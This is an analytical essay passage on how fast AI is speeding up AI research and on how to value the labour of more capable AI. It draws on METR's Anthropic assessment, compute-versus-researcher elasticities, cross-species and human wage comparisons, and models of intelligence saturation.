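Another way to estimate the speedup is to measure how fast models improve, rather than how fast people complete tasks. METR spent eleven weeks doing this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

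Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

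This was not an experiment, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The scores cover tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

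If the figure is right, algorithmic progress probably sped up by more than 1.9 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite training computation growing by a factor of four to five each year and algorithmic efficiency tripling. If the index responds equally to both and computation kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to be improving about three times as fast as before to account for the whole acceleration. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, they would be improving about twice as fast.

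All of this is consistent with a product of 0.56, because AI can make research much faster even when the product is below 1, as long as the laboratory keeps adding staff and chips.

### When ideas have to wait for chips

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested. How much the shortage of chips slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total research output.

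Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, research effort rises about 4.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold, and no number of researchers could double it. With an elasticity of zero, it doesn't rise at all.

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek had divided their resources between staff and chips up to 2024. When they counted computing power itself as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that people and chips replace each other easily. It was −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. A negative value is impossible in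 their model, but zero is well within the margin of error, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

Both answers come from the same spending records. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it, which looks like switching to the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so fast that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive, and companies still paid for it, which looks as if they could not do without it. Which answer is right depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a large model.

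Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version but warn that their data are rough. They had only one year's figure for how OpenAI split its computing between research and final training, and they applied it to every company and year. That assumption determines the number of large experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

OpenAI's use of its chips suggests that it is short of them. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the amount of chip capacity they used for one type of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If OpenAI had more chips than ideas for using them, much of that capacity would have stayed idle.

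A survey in OpenAI's November report provides a rough check on the size of the limit. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. If the two losses would reduce research effort equally, and the elasticities of effort with respect to computing power and staff are fixed and add up to 1, those elasticities are about 0.6 and 0.4. The agents would then be raising research effort by only about 23 percent, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for Anthropic. But the survey question was hypothetical and covered only three months, and Whitfill and Wu could not confirm that the elasticities are fixed.

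More researchers can make better use of limited chips by planning each experiment more carefully, stopping failing ones sooner and finding bugs before a run starts. They might also learn to predict how large models will behave from smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Human researchers already do this, so it eases the chip limit further only if AI becomes better at it than they are. The limit seems some way off for now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

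### Algorithms that only help large models

Chips could also limit progress because better algorithms help more on large training runs than on small ones, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025. The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency applies the same multiplier to both. They found that pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over five years, efficiency would improve less than 8-fold at the first rate and nearly 100-fold at the second.

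Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training computation multiplied by either algorithm quality or training computation, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computation, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until the laboratory buys more chips. If real algorithms were like this, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving models, however many AI researchers worked on it. The calibration's figure of 6.5 would also be in doubt, because it comes from the effect of more computation and may not apply to better algorithms.

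However, the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories expected to have far more chips each year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that help small models. If laboratories stopped getting more chips, AI researchers could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups do today. Past data can't show how much they would find, since no leading laboratory has had to try.

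### Why a real acceleration might stop

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe can fade quickly. In their example, training consists of two equally costly processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, but a second tenfold improvement adds only 9 percent. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

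In July 2026, METR published an experiment that shows this kind of slowdown. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR compared the agents' progress per dollar with that of people, whose labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, where agents quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more. The agents' results came from a single run, though, and a better model might make more progress.

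A spurt could also last longer than these examples suggest, because people can move to whatever the agents do badly, and each new model may be able to take over another part of the work. OpenAI's success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, including on the longer tasks. But the agents were three times as likely to succeed at watching a training run as at writing code to serve models, so progress on the hardest parts could lag for some time.

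### Forecasts of faster research

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. If computation kept growing four- to fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve nearly six times as fast as before to triple the overall rate. METR's findings at Anthropic fall well short of that, but they came only fourteen months after the survey, and forecasters might give higher odds now.

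People at the laboratories expect AI to speed up research more than it does today. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Both companies would still need chips and data centres to house them, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

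## Comparing the value of labour across species

Faster AI research matters to the economy only if more capable AI does more valuable work. Nobody has data on machines far more capable than today's, so people often reason from comparisons between animals. An ant earns nothing in a modern economy, and a chimpanzee earns almost nothing. A person, whose brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, can earn tens of thousands of dollars a year. If a modest difference in brains can raise earnings that much, another step of the same size might greatly increase the value of labour again.

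### How the analogy developed

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early comparison of this kind and tied it to jobs. He estimated that matching the image-processing circuits of the human retina would take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so he put it at roughly 100 million MIPS. By that measure, the mobile robots then on sale, at 10 MIPS, were barely at the level of insects, and only about 10,000 of them were working worldwide. Moravec expected demand to grow as robots reached the level of a guppy (1,000 MIPS), a lizard (5,000), a mouse (100,000) and a monkey (5 million). On his figures, computing power rises 500,000-fold from insect to monkey but only 20-fold from monkey to human.

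Moravec's scale stops at human level, and Yudkowsky asked whether the gains would continue beyond it. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, and he wanted to know how much of that difference came from better brains and could therefore happen again. He was writing about intelligence, not pay, but Carl Shulman later used the comparison to explain why computers have done so little for economic growth.

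### Bigger brains or better ones

Shulman told Patel that much of what sets people apart is brute force: a brain more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a longer childhood in which to train it. He relied on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who measures how many neurons brains contain by dissolving them and counting the cell nuclei. The number of neurons and the sizes of brain regions change in regular ways as brains get bigger, and she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

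He also explained why other species did not do the same. An animal with an even chance of dying every three months has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving a 30-month childhood, so it would rarely live to benefit from a brain that needs 30 months of learning. People avoided this problem because they were large, long-lived and able to learn a great deal from one another. AI developers don't face it, because the cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to its length.

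Yudkowsky thinks brain size explains much less of the difference between humans and apes. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution could have done it quickly, because organ size changes fast under strong selection. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

Shulman's own figures for living people also make it hard to credit brain size alone for the gap in cognitive ability between people and chimpanzees. One standard deviation in brain size is about 10 percent, and size has a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 with cognitive ability. He calculates that doubling the brain would add about two standard deviations of ability. That is the gap between an average person and someone in the top 2 or 3 percent, which is far smaller than the gap between a person and a chimpanzee. However, the calculation goes far outside the range of real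 human brains, and a healthy childhood could improve both size and ability.

This weakens the analogy, because only the difference in brain size is modest. If a redesign accounts for most of the difference in ability, nobody knows how big a step that redesign was, or what an equal step would look like in an AI system.

Yudkowsky draws one firmer conclusion from the fossil record. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When more efficient ways of thinking evolved, the brain could have shrunk, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so the benefits of additional thinking must still have outweighed the drawbacks. That counts against the idea that returns to intelligence fall off sharply somewhere below the human level.

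But in evolution, those returns come as surviving descendants, not wages. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of extreme intelligence, had one child. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that the evolutionary pressure for larger brains had eased by then. Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little from the record about how large the returns were.

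### Why doubling the number of computers did so little

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Shulman why economic growth hasn't sped up even though computers have improved enormously for decades.

Shulman replied that doubling the number of people in a place tends to double its output or more, once buildings and equipment catch up. Doubling the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by "maybe one-fifth of a doubling". At that elasticity of 0.2, each doubling of computing raises revenue by about 15 percent, and a thousandfold increase raises it only fourfold.

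Shulman's first reason is that computers could do only a small share of the tasks in the economy, such as arithmetic. His second is that they had very little computing power compared with brains. He considers an H100, an Nvidia chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, roughly comparable to a human brain in raw computation. Adding 10 million H100s to a world of 8 billion people would therefore increase the combined computing power of chips and brains by about 0.1 percent. Earlier computers were closer to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm, and nobody would expect doubling the number of flukeworms to double the economy. As computers learn to do more of what people do, Shulman expects the figure to rise from one-fifth to one or more.

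The one-fifth is a rough figure given in conversation, and it describes one industry's revenue rather than the economy's output. If revenue rises 15 percent while the quantity of computing doubles, the price per unit falls by about 43 percent. Revenue therefore understates what buyers gained, as it does with AI chatbots.

Treating computers as ants also understates their value, because computers do some things far better than any brain. If a computer's value depended on how its raw computation compared with a brain's, the industry should have earned next to nothing, but it became very large. Moravec had explained that evolution shaped brains to recognise things and find their way around, and that people do sums using billions of neurons when a few hundred, suitably wired, could do them much faster.

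AI has also gained abilities in a different order from Moravec's ladder. In 1995 an experimental car steered itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Three decades later, Noah Smith writes on his economics site Noahpinion, AI has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. Seeing and moving, which a mouse does well, have been harder to automate than research mathematics. No animal has this mix of abilities, so we can't estimate what the mix is worth from any animal's earnings.

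### What buyers of animal labour pay for

Some animals do earn their keep, and what people pay for has little to do with how clever they are.

The value of a horse's or an ox's labour is mostly in its muscle. One horsepower is about 746 watts, while a fit person can sustain perhaps 75 watts through a working day. An electric motor doing a horse's work for eight hours would use about 6 kilowatt-hours, which costs 90 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity to replace a person's muscles would cost 9 cents. A horse's strength is therefore worth about ten times a person's, but a labourer earns far more than 9 cents a day because employers are paying for dexterity, judgement and the ability to follow instructions.

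Machines can also make an animal's work much less valuable even when the animal is as capable as before. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the end of the First World War but about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had become cheaper. The pay for any kind of labour depends on what else could do the job, so an AI model's work would be worth less as soon as a competitor released a better model.

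Farmers in southern Thailand train macaques to pick coconuts, and a good one picks several times as many in a day as a person can. Police forces and customs services pay thousands of dollars for a trained detection dog, whose brain is much smaller than a chimpanzee's, so what people pay for an animal's labour doesn't rise steadily with its brainpower. Dogs get the work because they have excellent noses and people have spent thousands of years breeding them to cooperate.

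Even these prices overstate what the animal contributes. The price of a search by a dog and its handler also covers the handler's wage, the training, and the dog's food and housing. Valuing the dog alone would require its marginal product, the extra output from adding one more dog while all else stays the same. A dog without a handler finds nothing anyone can use, so its marginal product depends heavily on what else is in place.

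Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why people do not trade with ants. She thinks the usual answer, that ants have nothing to offer, is wrong. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, carry glue into cracks or keep other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner. These are guesses, but the cost is low enough to support her point that ants have something to offer. People do not trade with them because nobody can tell ants what to do or offer them payment.

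Chimpanzees would also be unreliable workers. One reader of Grace's essay replied that no service a chimpanzee could sell would be worth $20,000 a year, and that it might maul its employer at any moment. Robots have also lost work because they were unreliable, though their failures were less dangerous. Moravec reports that customers routinely returned machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, because they wanted at least six months without trouble.

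Much of the jump in pay between a chimpanzee and a person comes from the person's ability to take instructions and be trusted with a job. Today's AI systems already take instructions in ordinary language, so no future model can repeat the step from understanding no instructions to understanding them. Further gains in reliability could still be worth a lot.

### Whether language and culture were a one-time gain

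Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and in building on the inventions of earlier generations. Both were steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Physicists, for example, can improve their predictions of how the planets move, but they can't again go from having no physics to having some.

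Vinding adds that most of this change happened long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans probably had roughly our capacity to learn mathematics and science, but nobody could teach them any. Shulman compares the roughly 10 million people who once lived with stone axes to today's 8 billion with power stations and factories. Almost none of that growth in output came from better brains. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) likewise argues in *Anthology Super-Intelligence* that individual brainpower was not enough to make up for our lack of fangs and claws.

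A group's output therefore depends on more than what its members can do alone. When people in Tasmania became isolated in a small population, they lost some of their fishing techniques, though presumably not their intelligence. Smith's modern example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because each employee knows different tricks. A Zeiss worker's wage partly reflects the skill of their colleagues, and the same worker would earn nothing alone in a forest.

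Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013. He grants that humans crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. Speech passes on knowledge slowly and with many mistakes. AI systems could copy whole skills to one another, so people might be only 1 percent of the way past the communication threshold. A defender of Vinding's view can reply that the first 1 percent might be worth more than the other 99. Yudkowsky answers that the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet the industrial growth that followed it seems to have been larger than anything they brought.

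A calculation in Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* shows how later improvements in copying skills could remain valuable. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about 10 rounds of teaching on average. At 95 percent it survives for about 20, and by the same arithmetic at 99 percent for about 100. Software copies are practically exact. But people already write down much of what they know, so the gain from perfect copying may be smaller than in this calculation. A reader of the essay also pointed out that making each skill last longer doesn't necessarily increase the number of skills that can spread.

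In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questions whether chimpanzees are a good guide to the value of AI below human level. Chimpanzees are useless to employers because evolution never selected them for usefulness. It favoured whatever helped each animal have offspring, and passing on knowledge did little for that. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase much more smoothly in AI. If he is right, an AI system somewhat below human level would do a good deal of valuable work, and its value would not jump suddenly at the human level.

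Ngo is less sure. He gives a 45 percent probability to Christiano's kind of explanation for why other animals lack culture, partly because language is useless to a speaker without listeners. He gives 40 percent to the possibility that culture becomes useful quite suddenly once memory and social skills are good enough, in which case AI might also improve in jumps. He gives the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are simply complicated. He calls these estimates very rough.

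AI systems also learn from an enormous store of human writing, so they start with most of the benefit of accumulated culture, which early humans lacked. One participant in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that a modern language model trained in 1950, without the internet to learn from, might not have been able to do much.

Vinding's objection shows that the gap between chimpanzees and people is not a good measure of the next step, but it is much weaker evidence that the next step will be small. Biologists worked out the basics of evolution long ago but still can't cure most dementias, and a cure would be worth far more than a slightly better prediction of Mars's position.

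### How many curves fit the same species

Even if culture, muscle and obedience didn't matter, a handful of species would be far too few to extrapolate from. As an invented example, suppose a chimpanzee's work is worth $1 a day, a person's is worth $100, and the person's brain is three times as large. The table shows four rules that fit both figures exactly, and what each implies for a mind three times the size of a person's.

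| Rule | Value of the larger mind's work per day |
|---|---|
| Value jumps once, at a threshold between chimpanzee and human | $100 |
| Each additional unit of size adds the same amount | About $400 |
| Each tripling of size multiplies value by 100 | $10,000 |
| Each additional unit of size multiplies value by 10 | $100 million |

Adding the ant hardly helps. Its brain is tiny and its wage is zero, and every rule except the second gives it a value of a dollar or less. The second rule gives it a negative wage, but starting the line at the chimpanzee easily fixes this.

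The third rule, which is the one people usually have in mind, depends on the value of a chimpanzee's work, which nobody can measure. If that work is worth 1 cent a day rather than $1, the person's is worth 10,000 times as much instead of 100 times, and the prediction for the larger mind rises from $10,000 to $1 million a day. Assuming a lower value makes the analogy sound more impressive, but if the value is zero, the ratio is infinite and the rule gives no prediction.

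The forum post makes a similar objection to the analogy as applied to power. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they don't control the forest, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area dominates the rest, so humans are a single example rather than part of a trend.

There may also be a limit to how much intelligence can usefully improve. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, because further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Chess offers some support. Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3,600, only about 700 points above the best human, who is about 2,500 points above a beginner. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible move in every position, and nothing suggests that designing medicines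 or running factories has so little room for improvement. Smith thinks AI may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, but he still expects it to raise productivity a great deal because companies can build as much of it as they can pay for.

Comparing wages among humans avoids several of these problems. Wage data cover millions of workers instead of three or four species, and nearly all of those workers can talk, follow instructions and draw on the same stock of knowledge.

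## Comparing the value of labour across human skill levels

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that wages double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He found it plausible that a mind educated far beyond any human could earn 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical person with a graduate degree, though he didn't expect a million years of education to multiply wages by 10,000.

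Official US figures show somewhat smaller pay gaps than Shulman's. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over earned $738 a week in 2024 without a high school diploma, $1,543 with a bachelor's degree, and $2,363 with a professional degree, such as in medicine or law. Workers with a bachelor's degree therefore earned 2.1 times as much as those without a diploma, which fits Shulman's doubling. Those with a professional degree earned 3.2 times as much, which is near his quadrupling only if he meant four times the pay of the least educated workers, and is far below four times a university graduate's pay.

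About nine years of schooling separate the bottom of this ladder from the top, so pay rises by roughly 14 percent per year of school. At that rate, earning four times as much as a doctor or lawyer would take another 11 years of study, and earning 16 times as much would take 21. Nobody studies for that long, so no data can confirm this extrapolation. Education also doesn't cause the whole difference in pay, because people who get into medical school would probably have earned more than average anyway. Years of study are an awkward scale for AI too, because today's models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still can't do many jobs that a graduate can.

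### Pay and measured ability

Shulman gave Patel a much smaller figure for cognitive ability than for education, saying that the average return in income is "only one or two percent". He didn't say how much more ability this was for, but he almost certainly meant one IQ point. Grosse and Zhou (2021), in *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, reviewed studies from rich countries and found that each additional point goes with 0.5 to 2.5 percent higher earnings. For the United States they prefer 1.4 percent, from a study that controlled for family background and behaviour.

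It makes a large difference whether the percentage applies to each IQ point or each standard deviation. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that one standard deviation is 15 points. At 1.4 percent per point, a standard deviation is worth about 23 percent more pay, and the two standard deviations that Shulman expected from doubling the size of the brain would raise income by about 52 percent. If he had meant one or two percent per standard deviation, the same increase would raise income by only 2 to 4 percent.

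Even at 1.4 percent more pay per point, quadrupling someone's pay would take about 100 extra points, or more than six standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, probably nobody alive is that far above average. So either people who earn many times the average wage owe most of the difference to something other than their test scores, or each point raises pay by much more near the top.

The gains from ability and education also overlap. Grosse and Zhou cite an estimate that 72 percent of the effect of IQ on earnings comes from the extra schooling that abler people get, so multiplying the two gains together would be double counting.

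The same ability can also be worth different amounts at different times. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares an earlier and a later group of Americans, both at age 29. One standard deviation more ability was associated with 8.2 percent more income in the earlier group and 34 percent more in the later one. Age 29 is early in a career, especially for doctors and lawyers, so neither figure measures lifetime earnings.

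### Whether ability still pays at the top

Population-wide averages could hide a change near the top, which matters most for AI. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the data cover only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

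Finland shows the opposite pattern. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used very similar military data on more than 300,000 men. Average ability was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1 percent, so the relationship became steeper toward the top. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found the same in Norway, according to their paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö suggests that the countries may differ in what they count as earnings, or in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but he calls the disagreement a mystery.

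The Swedish result would be weak evidence about AI even if it held everywhere. It shows how able high earners are, whereas the question for AI is how much more an abler worker earns. Suppose pay depends on both ability and luck, and a few people are extraordinarily lucky. The very highest earners would mostly be the lucky ones, so average ability would level off at the top of the earnings range, even if each extra point of ability still raised pay as much as before. Terviö also measured average earnings at each level of ability, and found that they rose across the whole range, a little faster near the top.

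### Why output can differ more than ability

In most jobs, performance seems to rise steadily with ability. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which only 5 to 6 percent of studies found a nonlinear relationship between the two.

Invention and research are much more unequal. Terviö cites Finnish data in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. Scientific papers are even more concentrated. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested that this is because publishing research takes several abilities, such as choosing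 a good problem, recognising a result and finishing the write-up, and a weakness in any of them limits the others. If output is the product of these abilities, someone who is 50 percent better at each of eight will produce about 26 times as much.

On this account, an AI system could become far more productive by improving a little at every part of research, but would gain much less from improving enormously at a single part.

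Shulman told Patel that some AI researchers add more than ten times as much as the average employee, and their pay can differ by even more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was talking about a rival, and such offers could only have gone to a few people. But the sum isn't absurd, because a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $100 million a year from an idea that makes its computing 1 percent more efficient. An equally clever researcher with the same idea would save only $100,000 a year at a laboratory that spends $10 million. At either laboratory, a second researcher who arrived with the same idea would save nothing more.

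### What a million experts would be worth

A wage measures a worker's marginal product at best, and sometimes it doesn't measure even that. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that wages in finance had risen extraordinarily with no sign that finance workers had become more talented. It concluded that they were collecting rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere.

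A worker's marginal product also depends on their colleagues. Suppose a batch of chips is worth $1 million, and a mistake by any one of ten workers ruins it. Novices get their step right 90 percent of the time and experts 99 percent. Replacing one novice with an expert adds about $82,000 to the batch's expected value if the other nine workers are experts, but only about $35,000 if they are novices.

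The biggest problem with using wages to value AI is that AI can be copied. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 engineers can each redesign one factory a year. The most valuable redesign is worth $1 million, and each one after that is worth $500 less than the one before. The 1,000th is worth about $500,000, so an engineer earns roughly that much, which is ten times the $50,000 that a novice earns in a simpler job.

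A million perfect copies of these engineers would add only about $250 million a year, because another redesign is worth nothing after the 2,000th factory, so only 1,000 of the copies would have useful work. Multiplying a million by the engineers' wage gives $500 billion a year, which is 2,000 times too high. Even using the novice's wage gives a figure 200 times too high.

Something like this happened to the people who used to be employed as "computers" to do calculations by hand. Shulman points out that the world now does billions of times as much of that arithmetic, but its value has not grown to billions of times their wages, because the things arithmetic is useful for have not grown as much.

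The factory example undervalues extra copies of a good engineer because its list of jobs is fixed. In reality, the copies could also do other work, and people find new uses for things that become very cheap, as they did with arithmetic. Wages can also understate the value of work. The original 1,000 engineers earned $500 million in total for work worth about $750 million. The gap is much larger for inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to customers.

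### When geniuses stop being scarce

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models what happens when AI makes rare expertise plentiful. In the model, questions are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and people already know the answer to the one in the middle. The farther a question is from the middle, the less that answer helps. A perfect, effortless answer to any question is worth 1, the maximum.

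Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. At a distance d from the middle, their work is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance at which their guesses become too unreliable to use. Geniuses find the exact answer from scratch, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − ηd², where η (eta) is lower for more efficient geniuses.

Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2. At a distance of 0.05, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.8 and a genius's is worth 0.995, so the genius adds little. At 0.25, the routine worker's answer is worth nothing and the genius's is worth 0.875. At 0.5, the end of the line, the genius's answer is worth only 0.5. A manager with very few geniuses should therefore give them the questions that are just too hard for routine workers, and leave the hardest ones unanswered.

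The manager now gets an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are slightly less efficient than the human ones, with an η of 3. In the short run, the manager keeps routine workers on the same questions. Human geniuses move to the hardest questions, where their lead over AI is greatest, and AI answers everything in between. In the long run, the manager also gives AI the routine questions. Routine workers lose all their work because, with these numbers, AI answers those questions better than they do.

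The total value of all answers rises from 0.25 with routine workers alone to 0.75 with AI alone. More copies of the AI would add nothing, because every question already has an answer. Human geniuses also become less valuable, though their ability is unchanged. A genius could previously add as much as 0.875 by answering a question, but now adds at most 0.25 more than AI would.

The ceiling comes from the model's assumptions, though. The model treats new knowledge as something people use once and discard, so the line of questions never gets longer and answering one doesn't make the next easier. Real research builds on earlier answers and raises new questions, and much of a genius's value would come from that.

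### When physical inputs lag behind

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, locate the limit in the physical world. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs machines, hands or someone in the room. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. Output Y depends on the amounts of physical work P and intelligence work I:

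Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1−τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight of physical work, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution between physical work and intelligence, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. Because ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, a fixed multiple of physical work. They call this intelligence saturation.

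The table sets P, I and output to 1 at the start and holds physical work fixed. The first column of results uses the baseline values.

| Intelligence work multiplied by | Output if elasticity is 0.6 and physical weight is 0.2 | Output if elasticity is 0.6 and physical weight is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1.33 and physical weight is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 56 |
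| 1,000 | 10.5 | 2.8 | About 490 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | 2.8 | Unlimited |

In the baseline case, a hundredfold increase in intelligence work raises output almost ninefold, but the share of income that goes to intelligence falls from 80 percent to about 16 percent. Each unit of intelligence work earns 98 percent less than before, so today's wages would far overstate each unit's value in that economy.

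There is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1, and nobody has measured it. Kording and Marinescu borrow 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute between capital and labour, and chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration. Physical work also wouldn't stay fixed. In their full model, people who lose intelligence jobs move into physical ones, and capital in the United States has grown by about 3.4 percent a year since 1987. That growth is slow compared with AI's, but it would keep raising the ceiling.

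Some of the evidence they offer for saturation doesn't really test it. They cite the Swedish study, which the Finnish and Norwegian data contradict. They also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140. Many of them had fairly ordinary success, while two children his study had tested and rejected went on to win Nobel Prizes. These results are a good reason to doubt that IQ tests identify great scientists, but they provide little evidence about whether an economy with a fixed number of machines runs out of uses for intelligence.

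Their evidence from computers is more relevant. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to yearly growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power grew exponentially. Saturation would explain this, but so would the fact that those computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks.

### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

François Chollet, who compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, thinks the limit lies in intelligence itself. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with "an optimality bound". The idea is that minds differ in how efficiently they turn information into skill, but none can get more out of the information than it contains. Chollet thinks the smartest people are not quite at the bound. He grants that machines will be faster and have perfect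 memories, but says people can get most of those advantages from notebooks, computers and other tools.

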